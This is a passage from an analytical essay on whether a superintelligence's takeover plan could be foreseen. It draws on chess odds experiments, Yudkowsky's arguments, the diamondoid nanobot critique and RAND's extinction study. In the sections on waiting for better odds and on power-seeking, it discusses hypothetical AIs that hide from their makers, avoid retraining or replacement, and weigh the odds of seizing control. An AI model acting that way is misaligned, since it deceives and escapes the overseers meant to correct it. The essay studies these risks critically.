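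Other work on chess networks is mixed. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found many human concepts in AlphaZero's network, which was trained without human games. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper ones, which they describe as drifting toward "alien representations". The deeper layers may contain ideas that people would find baffling, or ones they would follow easily but have never named.

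### Plans that people would not recognise

Yudkowsky calls the most extreme case strong cognitive uncontainability. An agent has this property if it has winning strategies that humans would not recognise as winning even if shown them in advance. Arbital's *Strong uncontainability* explains it with an air conditioner. A person from the 10th century, asked how people in the 20th century might cool a house, could reasonably suggest building somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room. But even a very clever person from that time would not recognise a design for an air conditioner as a good answer. An air conditioner works because a gas heats up when compressed and cools when it expands again, and because electricity can drive the compressor. Without knowing these facts, the person would see an odd metal box and have no reason to prefer it to the stream.

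The 10th-century person in this example lacks knowledge rather than intelligence, since people in both centuries had the same kind of brain. A working air conditioner would convince them at once, and a patient teacher could supply the facts they need to understand the design. The Arbital entry leaves open the separate question of whether a superintelligence could do things that nobody could explain to humans even afterwards, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee.

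The entry describes two arguments for expecting a superintelligence to have unrecognisable strategies. One is that some domains are rich and only partly known. Human psychology is one such domain. People have repeatedly been surprised by new ways of influencing each other, so there are probably more to discover. This is plausible, but a surprising method of persuasion may still be recognisable. Confidence tricks surprise their victims, yet a victim who reads a description of the trick beforehand can usually see why it might work.

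The other argument is an induction from history. The 10th century could not have foreseen the methods of the 20th, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first to know all the laws that matter. But the gap between those centuries came from a thousand years of experiments, instruments and accumulated records, and a superintelligence would begin with roughly the knowledge humans have now. It might notice things in the existing data that everybody has missed, but the data might not contain evidence of the unknown laws, and new experiments take time.

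A superintelligence would also have to be able to use the knowledge, because the entry's definition requires that the agent have options that let it carry out the strategies it conceives. A visitor to the 10th century who understood air conditioning perfectly would still have no compressor or electricity. A superintelligence with a brilliant design might likewise have to wait for someone to build the factory.

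On the opposing side, the entry gives chemistry as an example of a well-understood domain. Chemists know its rules precisely and how they arise from the behaviour of molecules, so they can be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. The entry also cites the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of alien civilisations in such a large and old universe. The absence of visitors would be harder to explain if faster-than-light travel were possible, so it is weak evidence that no intelligence can travel that fast.

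These are good reasons to rule out certain feats, but not surprising ways of doing what the rules allow. Chess players know all the rules of chess and still missed AlphaZero's queen sacrifice. Mathematicians chose their own axioms and still did not know whether the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was true. When the rules are well known, people can check a surprising plan once somebody reveals it, so such a plan is much more likely to be hard to find than unrecognisable.

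A domain can also be less closed than it looks. Yudkowsky imagines a program that plays only noughts and crosses, but which might use its transistors as a radio to reach the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the other player. The example is far-fetched, but a takeover plan would not stay inside one well-understood domain. If even one important step depended on something people did not know, they might reject the whole plan as unworkable.

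So premises 2 and 3 are plausible but much less secure for unrecognisable plans. The history of technology shows that such plans can exist, but not how many remain or whether a superintelligence could find and use one soon enough to matter.

### Whether humans can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that humans are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* notes that he places AI in the same category. He compares minds to computers, since a simple computer can carry out any computation that a powerful one can, given enough time and memory. Similarly, he thinks people differ in what they know, but any mind can grasp an idea that another can. According to *David Deutsch & Humanity's Infinite Reach*, he concludes that there is no categorical difference between humans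 and a superintelligent AI.

If Deutsch is right, it is a mistake to compare humans to a chimpanzee facing an air conditioner, because humans are universal explainers and chimpanzees are not. A superintelligence might know more and think faster, but it could in principle explain any of its plans to a person.

Critics doubt that the comparison with computers proves ordinary humans are universal. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects that computers which can all run the same programs in theory are not equally capable in practice, because their memory and speed are limited. Deutsch replies that people could extend their minds with extra memory and computing power. The critic answers that a sufficiently extended person would have a different kind of intelligence, so this would not show that ordinary humans are universal. The interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast similarly asked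 Deutsch whether people who struggle to find the expiry date on a driving licence could have created the theory of quantum computing.

Following instructions is also different from understanding them. In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion of Deutsch's book, one contributor remarks that a child in kindergarten could learn the symbol manipulations behind any computation but would have no idea what they were for. Another adds that if there were something humans could not think of, they would not notice the gap. That nobody can name an incomprehensible idea is therefore poor evidence that there are none.

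Readers can assess the authorship argument without settling this dispute, because universality in principle is of little use to an author with a deadline. Deutsch's claim is about what people could understand with enough time and the right explanations. It does not imply that they will find those explanations by a certain date, just as owning a computer that can run every program does not mean having written them all. He could consistently hold that every mathematician is able to understand the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and that none of them was going to find it by 2026. A novelist who had to include that disproof in a book in 2025 would have been unable to do so, even if Deutsch is right that people are universal explainers.

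Deutsch's claim does not rule out unrecognisable plans either. The 10th-century householder is a universal explainer by Deutsch's standards and could have learned the physics of gases from a good teacher, but without one would have seen only an odd metal box in the design. Deutsch's argument counts only against the much stronger claim that no amount of explanation could make some plans comprehensible.

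### What the authorship argument requires

The authorship argument is about what a story contains, and a story can't contain a plan that nobody thought of, whether or not readers would have understood it. Overlooked plans are enough for the argument if one of them is better than any plan people did think of. The argument is stronger if the plans are hard to find, because a more careful author or a larger team would probably miss them too. The evidence from chess and mathematics supports this stronger version.

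Yet people often take the argument to be about unrecognisable plans, partly because Vinge compared humans facing a superhuman mind to a dog beside a bright man, and a dog would not understand television even if someone explained it. The claim that the plan would be unrecognisable is stronger, and it needs separate reasons to think that important facts about physics or psychology are still unknown and that a superintelligence could discover and exploit them. A critic who finds those reasons weak may be right about unrecognisable plans, but has not shown that any human author could have written down the superintelligence's actual plan.

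The difference matters to people defending against a takeover. If a superintelligence's plan were merely hard to find, a security team that intercepted it could see the danger and act, but if it were unrecognisable, the team might read it and conclude that it was harmless.

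## Predicting the ending without the moves

People who say that nobody can write down a superintelligence's plan often add that they know humans would lose a conflict with it. These two claims can seem inconsistent, because we don't normally trust a forecast from someone who cannot describe any of the steps leading to the result.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that someone can predict how a chess game will end without being able to predict its moves. He imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two apart by their moves. If he had to guess the next move, he would choose the best one he could find, regardless of whose turn it was. But his belief that Kasparov is the better player still has content, because he can use it to predict that Kasparov will win. A vast number of final positions would count as a win for Kasparov,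 so the prediction doesn't specify what the board will look like, but a draw or a win for Mr. G would count against it.

Yudkowsky had made the point more sharply in an essay posted the day before. Suppose he writes down, for every position, the probability he gives to each move Kasparov might make, and a computer then picks moves at random with those probabilities. His forecast of the next move is the same against either opponent, yet he expects to beat the computer easily and lose badly to Kasparov. If the computer makes a move he thought unlikely, it is probably a blunder, but if Kasparov makes one, he has probably seen something Yudkowsky missed. Yudkowsky can forecast the ending because he knows that Kasparov chooses moves in order to win and is good at it, not because he has added up forecasts of single moves.

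The friend driving to the airport through a strange city is a similar case. Yudkowsky needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. He does not need to know where the journey starts. But the example assumes that the friend has a working car and that nobody is blocking the road, which are two of the main things in dispute in a conflict between an AI and humanity.

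### Hard calls and easy calls

*Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, the introduction to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, distinguishes predictions that are hard to make from those that are easy. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two of their examples. Nobody can predict which numbers a person will choose for a lottery ticket or which will be drawn, but it is easy to predict that the ticket will lose. Nobody can work out where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but the cube will melt. Yudkowsky and Soares think the method a superintelligence would use against humanity is a hard call, but that its ability to win is "a very easy call".

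Quirk likes the distinction but complains that the physics example makes their forecast seem as certain as a natural law. The comparison has a further problem. The lottery and the ice cube are easy to predict because very few combinations of numbers win and nearly all arrangements of the molecules in hot water contain no ice. Nobody has counted the possible futures of a conflict with a superintelligence. Counting them would not settle the matter anyway, because a superintelligence would steer towards the futures it wanted, however rare they were. The forecast is much more like the one about Kasparov, so it needs evidence about the player and the game.

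Quirk also collected the book's other easy calls, including that Stockfish will beat the reader at chess and that Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant whose plane broke up in the air in 1972, would die in the crash. She survived, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite her survival to show that easy calls can fail. Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less sure that it would decide to.

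### What the chess forecast relies on

Predicting that Kasparov will win a chess game relies on knowing that he wants to win. A parent playing a small child may be trying to lose, and a more skilful parent will lose more reliably. To predict that an AI would end up in control, a forecaster has to show that it would want control, or want something that control would help it get. Bostrom's thesis that intelligent agents with different final goals would converge on many of the same instrumental goals is meant to show this, but the chess example doesn't support it because the thesis is about motives. Some defenders avoid the issue by claiming only that a superintelligence would win if it were in conflict with humanity. That claim is reasonable, but it leaves open how likely the conflict is.

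Chess also has fixed rules, so both players know every legal move and neither can invent a new piece. Yudkowsky and Soares think the lack of such rules outside chess would help the superintelligence. Their best guess is that it would attack with technology people had not thought possible, as the Spanish did when they used guns against the Aztecs. Guns don't fully explain the Spanish victory, however, since many thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic also helped. An AI might find human allies too, but whether people would join it is a separate question from whether it could build better weapons. Unknown rules can also hurt the cleverer side. Unlike a chess plan, a plan for a new machine often fails for reasons its designer could not have worked out by reasoning alone.

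A chess rating summarises the results of many games and lets a forecaster predict a result without knowing how either player thinks. Nobody can give a superintelligence a rating for conflicts with humanity, because there have not been any. AI systems have beaten people at Go and proved theorems that people could not, which is good evidence of skill at Go and mathematics but does not provide a rating for such conflicts. Yudkowsky's parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) mocks a club player, Mr. Humman, who puts himself in the same "top tier" as the town's champion and dismisses the champion's strength as mere versatility. The parable is a fair criticism of anyone who denies that some minds plan better than others, but a forecaster still has to show how much of an advantage better planning gives outside chess.

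Finally, both chess players start with the same sixteen pieces. A newly built AI would start with some computers that belong to other people, while humans would have the armies, the factories and the power stations. Chess players can study unequal starts by playing at odds, which means the stronger player removes some of their own pieces before the game begins.

### An amateur with an extra queen

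*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* describes a series of odds games that the blogger titotal played against Stockfish 14. The post responds to Robert Miles, who compared humanity fighting an AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster and concluded that discussing the details of such a fight was pointless. The blogger estimated their own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at about 3549. With equal forces, the rating formula gives the amateur about one chance in 1.3 million, though titotal warns that such estimates are crude when the gap is so large.

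| Stockfish starts without | Amateur's extra material | Games | Amateur's wins | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A queen | 30% | 10 | 9 | about 90% | 55–100% |
| Two bishops | 18% | 4 | 2 | about 50% | 7–93% |
| A rook | 14% | about 50 | 1 | about 2% | 0.1–11% |

The amateur also played a few games with an extra knight and lost them all. With an extra queen, the amateur did about as well as a player rated 3900 would without one.

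The winning method was simply to exchange pieces. Under the usual scoring, in which a queen is worth nine points and a pawn one, the amateur began with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a 30 per cent advantage. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would make the score 27 to 18, a 50 per cent advantage, and leave Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps with.

An extra rook is worth only one point less than two extra bishops, but it helped titotal far less against Stockfish. A rook starts in the corner and usually becomes useful late in the game, so titotal was in effect playing the opening on equal terms, and had usually lost most of the advantage by the time the rook could join in. Humanity's resources might be hard to use for a similar reason, since an army is not much help against an AI if nobody knows what to attack.

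An advantage is also worth less to a weak player. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, thinks an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon blunder a piece anyway. As a child, titotal often lost to a chess-playing father despite having an extra queen. So the lesson for AI depends partly on how well humanity would use its advantages.

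The experiment was informal and its numbers are rough. It had only one human player, whose rating came from an online conversion. Four games with two extra bishops are far too few to estimate the true win rate. The rook series stopped at the first win, which tends to overstate the winner's chances. Stockfish had only one second per move, but titotal also won easily with an extra queen when Stockfish had more time.

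We can't tell from this what the equivalent of a queen would be in a conflict with an AI. titotal thinks it would have to be a numerical advantage far greater than 30 per cent, since generals have often won while badly outnumbered, and adds that secrecy, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side. Even so, Stockfish lost nine games out of ten to an amateur, so greater skill does not guarantee victory.

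### An engine trained to play from behind

One reply is that Stockfish is the wrong opponent. It chooses the moves that work best against the strongest replies. When it is a queen down, nearly every move loses against best play, so it gives little preference to positions where an amateur would go wrong.

Volunteers have since built versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, for odds games. Kaufman reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that these versions passed a million games on the website Lichess in December 2025. To train one, the developers have a neural network play several hundred thousand games with pieces missing against another network that imitates human players. The first network learns how to play from behind and what mistakes people tend to make. During a game, it looks for moves that a human is likely to answer badly.

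*Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put an early version, playing without its queen, at about 1800 on Lichess's rapid scale. titotal was rated 1600 on the same scale, and a player 200 points behind should score about 24 per cent. The early version would therefore probably have beaten titotal most of the time, whereas Stockfish lost nearly every game with the same handicap.

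Later versions are stronger. With an extra queen, Kaufman, who is 78, generally loses to the engine in blitz games, which last a few minutes, and generally wins when he has more time. Even very strong players struggle in bullet games, which are faster still. According to the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, the record bullet score against it among people who had played at least ten games was almost 35 per cent.

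Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize that Kaufman offered in 2026 to the first strong titled player who could come out ahead over thirty consecutive blitz games against the engine. The engine started each game without its queen, and its opponent started without a knight. The engine scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games against strong players, so Kaufman allowed them an extra second per move. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, eventually won the prize with a score of 20 to 14. No other master or grandmaster managed an even score under those conditions. Beating the engine took more than seventy moves on average. It often steered towards blocked positions where its opponents could not see how to use their advantage.

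These results have their own biases. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who keep winning get bored and stop, or choose a smaller handicap, while people who keep losing carry on. The engine also moves quickly, and people tend to copy its pace. With enough extra material, even a near-beginner can win. One commenter who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games in their life beat the engine after several attempts when it started without its bishops and knights.

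Skill still cannot overcome a large enough handicap, but the handicap has to be much larger against an opponent that has studied human weaknesses. A superintelligence could study them too, using the enormous written record of how people behave. It could also think so quickly that its human opponents would always be short of time, much as in blitz chess. But it could not practise on hundreds of thousands of complete games, as the odds engines did.

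### Waiting for better odds

Another reply is that an AI could choose when the game begins, whereas a chess player who is a queen down still has to move on their turn. The AI could go on doing useful work for its makers until they had given it access to more computers, money and machinery. One commenter on titotal's post objects that a hostile AI "isn't going to politely announce itself at its weakest position". In Bostrom's story, this waiting is the period of secret preparation.

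titotal's scenario is one in which people discover the AI early, while it still relies on them for electricity and servers. In that case, titotal writes, it is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm". The commenter need not disagree with that. Their dispute is mainly about whether people would discover the AI in time.

But waiting is risky for the AI. Its makers might retrain it or replace it with a newer model, and the longer it pretends, the more chances they have to notice. They also start with advantages, since they can copy the AI and test it in invented situations as often as they like. The commenter calls the detection of deceit "a battle of brains", which assumes that the cleverer side would win. This is the same inference from skill to victory, applied to the earlier contest over detection. It may be more plausible there, because hiding takes fewer resources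 than fighting, but it still needs its own evidence.

### Very skilful is not all-powerful

No amount of skill will beat a careful child at noughts and crosses. Physics also limits what skill can achieve, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in the chapter *We'd Lose* when answering the charge that they are imagining impossible technology. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* raises a more practical objection. It calls chess "a poor model", and the critic suspects that wars and elections are too complex for anyone to understand and control perfectly, however clever. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book also treats whether a hostile AI would succeed as an open question.

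A defender can answer that winning does not require perfect control. Yudkowsky's friend, driving to the airport, cannot predict the traffic, but he can turn around at a closed road. A superintelligence that could not forecast an election a year ahead might still respond to each week's news better than its opponents. This answer is stronger the more chances the AI has to recover from mistakes. An AI whose first attempt failed in public might not get another, so it might need a plan that worked the first time, in a world it could not fully predict.

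### Many routes to one ending

Yudkowsky and Soares give a different reason for being more confident about the ending than about any story. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that an outcome can be more predictable than the pathway "because many paths lead to the same destination". A critic who shows that one path is blocked therefore hasn't ruled out the others.

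Suppose there are ten possible routes to a takeover, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of being workable. The chance that at least one is workable is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. A forecaster could then be fairly confident that a workable route exists while thinking that any particular route probably would not work.

Forecasting victory from this requires two more assumptions. The first is that the AI can tell which routes are workable. If it had to pick one blindly and got only one attempt, its chance of success would be 20 per cent, no matter how many routes there were. A superintelligence would surely do better than that, but it might be unable to check some routes without trying them.

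The other assumption is that the routes do not share a weak point. If the airport is on an island with a single bridge, it makes no difference how many roads lead to the bridge. In most takeover stories, the AI has to stay hidden for a while, keep its computers running and get physical work done by people or machines. Suppose all ten routes depend on the AI staying hidden, it has a 50 per cent chance of doing so, and each route's 20 per cent chance of working applies only if it does. The chance that at least one route works then falls from 89 per cent to about 45 per cent. Adding more routes that depend on the AI staying hidden could never raise it above 50 per cent.

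The defenders may also have many routes to success. They might notice the AI's theft of computing power, a human helper might confess, or a rival AI might expose it. Counting the ways to take over without counting the ways to be stopped would make almost any ambitious plan look certain to succeed. In *disjunctions antipredictions etc*, Yudkowsky recommends asking which futures are allowed and which are prohibited, and thinks that propositions about the future that seem forced "should be relatively rare". The claim that a superintelligence would win is such a proposition, and the many routes to takeover support it only if human success is close to prohibited.

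### What has to be shown separately

Someone who cannot say how a superintelligence would win may still have good grounds for saying that it would. But the authorship argument does not supply those grounds, so the forecast needs separate support on four points:

1. The AI would want control, or want something else badly enough to take control in order to get it.
2. Better planning would make a large difference in such a conflict, as it does in chess and does not in noughts and crosses.
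3. The AI would start with enough resources to use its advantage, or could get them before people stopped it.
4. At least one workable route would survive the obstacles that all the routes share.

People can estimate whether a superintelligence would win without knowing its plan. A security engineer can estimate how long an AI could use stolen computers before somebody noticed, without knowing what it would do with them. An economist can ask how much of the world's industry would keep running if people stopped cooperating. They might both conclude that the AI would probably win, or that it would be at a large disadvantage with no time to recover.

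## Takeover stories as lower bounds

A written plan can help people judge whether a superintelligence would win, even if the superintelligence would never use it. Companies use similar reasoning when they pay a security firm to break into their own offices. If the firm's employee gets in through a bathroom window, the company learns that a burglar could get in too, provided the burglar climbs at least as well. It does not learn that any burglar is coming, or that one would choose that window, since a better burglar might go through the loading bay.

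On the lower-bound reading, a takeover story describes a plan that a superintelligence could use or improve on, just as the bathroom window was one way into the building. But unlike the employee's climb through that window, the plan in a takeover story has never been carried out.

### What the reading claims

The lower bound is on the superintelligence's chance of success. Suppose every plan open to humans is also open to the superintelligence, and it chooses and carries out plans at least as well as humans would. Then its best chance of taking control is at least as high as the chance the best human-written plan would have against the same defenders.

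To put this more formally, let *c* be the chance that a plan would succeed if someone carried it out exactly as written, and *s* the chance that it would succeed in the superintelligence's hands. Then:

highest *s* among all plans open to the superintelligence ≥ highest *s* among the written plans ≥ highest *c* among the written plans

The first step holds because the superintelligence can choose any of the written plans, and having more plans to choose from cannot make the best one worse. The second holds because the superintelligence carries out each plan at least as well as its author described.

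Someone who reads the same story as a forecast expects events to follow it. The authorship argument weakens the forecast, since it implies that a superintelligence would do something else, but it doesn't weaken the lower bound. A wrong detail also matters less for the bound. If the story's AI bribes a night watchman and the real building has no watchman, the forecast is wrong, but the bound still holds if the plan would have worked without him.

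Yudkowsky and Soares use their story about Sable in a third way. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it an illustration of how the future could go and write that their case depends on the book's arguments rather than the story's details. An illustration doesn't require an estimate of how likely the plan is to succeed, but a lower bound does, because the bound is only as high as that chance.

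### Abilities, defenders and the choice of plan

A superintelligence's advantage is in thinking, but plans also require bodies, money and other people's trust. A colonel plotting a coup can telephone officers who have served under him for ten years. An AI could understand this plan perfectly and still be unable to use it, because the officers have no reason to obey a stranger. It could try to recruit the colonel, but that adds a step that might fail. A takeover story is therefore a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do only if the AI has, or can get, everything the plan requires.

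The bound also depends on which AI the story is compared with. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown before it could cause a catastrophe on this scale, although some agents had already acted maliciously on their own. A story whose AI has those abilities may give a lower bound for a future system that also has them, but not for the systems of 2026.

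Keeping the defenders fixed is hard because they may act differently if they know what the attacker can do. An extra option never worsens the best result available to someone acting alone, but it can when an opponent knows about it. Guards who know that a prisoner is an expert lock-picker may watch him so closely that he is less likely to escape than a clumsy prisoner. Similarly, people who knew they had built a superintelligence might disconnect it from the internet, but leave a less capable machine connected. An author therefore has to estimate the plan's chances against people who know what they are facing, or explain why they would not know.

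Publishing a takeover plan gives security teams a chance to prepare for it, which may make the plan less likely to work. A superintelligence that keeps its plan to itself does not have this problem.

The superintelligence also has to choose well. If it mistakes a plan with a 3 per cent chance of success for one with a 30 per cent chance, it may do worse than a human who picked a sound plan by luck. A superintelligence should rarely make this mistake, but nobody has much practice at judging takeover plans. It may also care about things besides success, such as speed. It might prefer a plan with an 80 per cent chance of working this year to one with a 90 per cent chance of working in fifty years. The lower bound therefore applies to the best plan available to the superintelligence, and the plan it picks may have a lower chance of success.

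### Could and would

The lower bound applies only to the chance that a takeover would succeed if the superintelligence attempted one. If that chance is at least 10 per cent and the chance of an attempt is 20 per cent, the chance of a takeover is at least 2 per cent. If the superintelligence would never try, the chance of a takeover is zero, even if its plans would work.

How likely an AI is to attempt a takeover also depends on how likely it is to succeed. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that an AI would try to take over only if this were rational from its own point of view, with a realistic chance of working. Suppose an AI values control of the world at 100 points, carrying on as it is at 30, and being discovered and deleted at zero. An attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success is worth 10 points on average, so the AI does better by carrying on. An attempt would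 make sense only if the chance of success were above 30 per cent.

An AI like this could have a one-in-ten chance of taking over the world and no intention of trying. So a bound on what a superintelligence could do does not establish what it will do. A modest written plan may also give readers false comfort. They might correctly conclude that no sensible AI would gamble on a 10 per cent chance, while the AI has found a plan with a 60 per cent chance and is preparing to use it.

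### Three plans and their odds

Suppose people have written three takeover plans whose chances of success, by the best available estimates, are 10, 5 and 1 per cent. If all the conditions hold, the superintelligence's best chance is at least 10 per cent.

The lower bound is the highest of the three figures rather than their sum, because the AI may not get a second attempt if the first fails. If the plans succeed or fail independently and the AI could tell in advance which would work, its chance would rise to about 15 per cent. Both figures are alarming but far from certainty, so someone who thinks a superintelligence would almost certainly win needs other evidence.

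If experts find a serious flaw in the first plan and lower their estimate of its chance of success to 0.5 per cent, the second plan becomes the best one written, and the lower bound falls to 5 per cent.

| | Before the experts' review | After it |
|---|---|---|
| First written plan | 10% | 0.5% |
| Second written plan | 5% | 5% |
| Third written plan | 1% | 1% |
| Lower bound from the written plans | 10% | 5% |
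| Best plan nobody has written (imaginary figure) | 60% | 60% |

Neither the authors nor the experts can see the last row. If an unwritten plan has a 60 per cent chance of working, the superintelligence's best chance was 60 per cent before the review and remains so after it. But if no unwritten plan is better than the second written one, its best chance was always 5 per cent, and the original lower bound of 10 per cent was false. How much the experts' review should change anyone's guess about the last row is a separate question.

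A proven lower bound in mathematics can't fall. De Grey's network proved that painting the infinite surface takes at least five colours, so later work could only raise that number. The 10 per cent in the example could fall because it was only an estimate, and a better estimate replaced it. Estimates of this kind rest on very little evidence. Axios calls the odds people give of an AI catastrophe a "gut feeling". Anyone who calls a takeover story a lower bound is relying on such an estimate, even if they never state a number.

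A low bound can still be important. If a written plan really gave a superintelligence a 5 per cent chance of taking control of the world, that would be a strong reason not to build one before learning much more about what it would want.

### Yudkowsky's "lower-bound model"

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He writes that a sufficiently powerful AI with a reasonable channel to the outside world "will not find it difficult" to gain overwhelming capabilities that do not depend on human infrastructure. His "lower-bound model" of how it would then kill everyone is a version of the nanotechnology plan that Bostrom borrowed from him, in which people unwittingly help the AI make microscopic machines.

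The passage mixes three claims that sound like lower bounds. The first is about physics: Yudkowsky writes that he chose nanotechnology because other people have analysed in some detail the least that such machines should be able to do. The second is about strategy, and says that an AI could use a plan at least as good as this one. The third is about how bad defeat would be. He writes that losing to such an AI looks "at least as deadly" as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second.

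The claim about physics does not establish the claim about strategy. An analysis of what tiny machines could do once they exist does not show how to build the first one, how long that would take or whether anybody would notice. Aeroplanes were physically possible in the 10th century, but a plan to win a war with them would have failed. The claim about severity does not establish the claim about strategy either, because a total defeat can still be unlikely.

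Yudkowsky gives no probability, but "will not find it difficult" suggests a very high one. For the nanotechnology plan alone to support a lower bound that high, each of its essential steps must be close to certain. Critics used to doubt one of these steps, asking how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without computers the size of planets. Yudkowsky notes that they ask this less often since DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of folded proteins. This is a fair reply to those critics and a warning against declaring a calculation impossible, but the rest of the plan still needs to be argued for.

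### What happened when people tried

The blogger who played Stockfish with an extra queen is a computational physicist who simulates materials at the nanoscale. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023) traces the history of this plan. "Diamondoid bacteria" is Yudkowsky's name for the machines, and "diamondoid" refers to very strong, stiff materials related to diamond. titotal could not find the full phrase before a September 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky.

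The underlying idea is much older. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed factories too small to see that would assemble materials molecule by molecule and could copy themselves. In the early 2000s, the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build one from diamond-like materials. It expected to complete the first three of its four stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

Nearly everyone in the group worked on theory. One of their papers simulated a tool meant to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and let go of them. The better of two designs failed four times out of five, because the atoms tended to stick to the tool. A later paper reported success every time in a more advanced simulation, which titotal found hard to believe.

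Only one experimental team took part, under the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. Moriarty told titotal that the team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of its surface. With images that poor, they could not have checked whether they had placed two atoms correctly. They switched to silicon, which is easier to work with, and operated a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have ended by the early 2010s.

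Titotal guessed that, at the 2023 rate of progress, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if anyone could build them at all. He concluded that a technology isn't inevitable just because it is "not proven to be impossible". As things stood, he considered the plan a poor one for humanity's enemies and thought people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping it.

AI has become much better at theoretical work since 2023, when it helped titotal mainly with code and paperwork. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 make the 60-year estimate look less secure. But the diamond project stopped because the experiments were slow and difficult, not for lack of theory. A cleverer theorist would still have had to wait for someone to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last attempt failed. An automated laboratory could do much of this, though titotal points out that somebody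 would have to build the laboratory without nanotechnology.

One commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* objected that the post hardly considers the kind of superintelligence Yudkowsky has in mind. This is largely right, since titotal limited the analysis to roughly the next decade and assumed that AI would not rapidly improve itself. Another commenter responded to the point that good chemical simulations can take weeks on a supercomputer, arguing that weeks or even months would not be long for a patient AI that nobody was watching. That is also fair, but the plan then depends on the AI staying hidden that whole time.

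titotal did not show that a superintelligence could not carry out the plan, but a critic does not have to show that to undermine the bound. If experts can say only that the plan might work, for all anyone knows, then nobody has a reason to put its chance above any particular figure. The only lower bound the plan supports is then zero, which everybody accepted before Yudkowsky wrote the essay. He may have good reasons for thinking that a superintelligence would win, but they would have to be about superintelligence in general, because this plan does not supply them.

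One commenter suggested that a different kind of microscopic replicator would serve the same purpose without diamond. Perhaps it would, but that is a new plan, and people who know the relevant science would need to estimate its chance of success separately from that of the plan it replaces.

### An AI that kills the people it needs

A plan can also work exactly as written without giving the AI control of anything. AI Impacts quotes Yudkowsky's line about everyone dropping dead within the same second and replies that in a conflict "both sides could lose". If everybody died tomorrow, nobody would run the power stations or repair the grid. The specialised chips that run AI systems last about five to seven years, and replacing them depends on one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job, and other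 companies have struggled to copy it. An AI that killed those engineers would lose people it needs to keep running.

The post considers several ways around this problem. The AI might work out how to do all these jobs itself, but it could not be sure of succeeding without practice, and people would probably notice the practice, since a private electricity grid or chip factory is much harder to hide than an intention. It might persuade or force the right people to work for it, but there are a lot of them, spread across many countries. It might not care about its own survival, but then it would probably not have the long-term goals that are supposed to make an AI want power.

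A reader objected that the post was written without trying to think like an AI that wants to solve these problems, and so misses obvious partial solutions. The objection has some merit. The AI would not need to run the whole modern economy, for example, and might need only enough robots, solar panels and spare chips to keep a small part of itself running while it built more. Whether such a small start would grow or break down is an engineering question that nobody has tested.

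In Yudkowsky's plan, the AI first uses nanotechnology to become independent of human infrastructure. If the machines work as he describes, the AI Impacts argument does not apply. Otherwise the AI still needs the people it was going to kill, so this reply to AI Impacts depends on having a good answer to titotal.

The argument is much weaker against other takeover stories. An AI that took control and kept people at work would still have its engineers. So AI Impacts gives a reason to doubt that a takeover would begin by killing everyone, but less reason to doubt that one could succeed.

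### RAND's search for a route to extinction

The most systematic attempt to examine written plans is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

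The researchers counted the AI as successful only if every human died, so the collapse of civilisation was not enough. They asked whether an AI could do this, leaving aside whether it would try. They then took three dangers that people already regard as threats to the species and asked how an AI might exploit each one.

The team found that nuclear weapons were the least likely route to extinction, and saw no plausible way for AI to cause it with them. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

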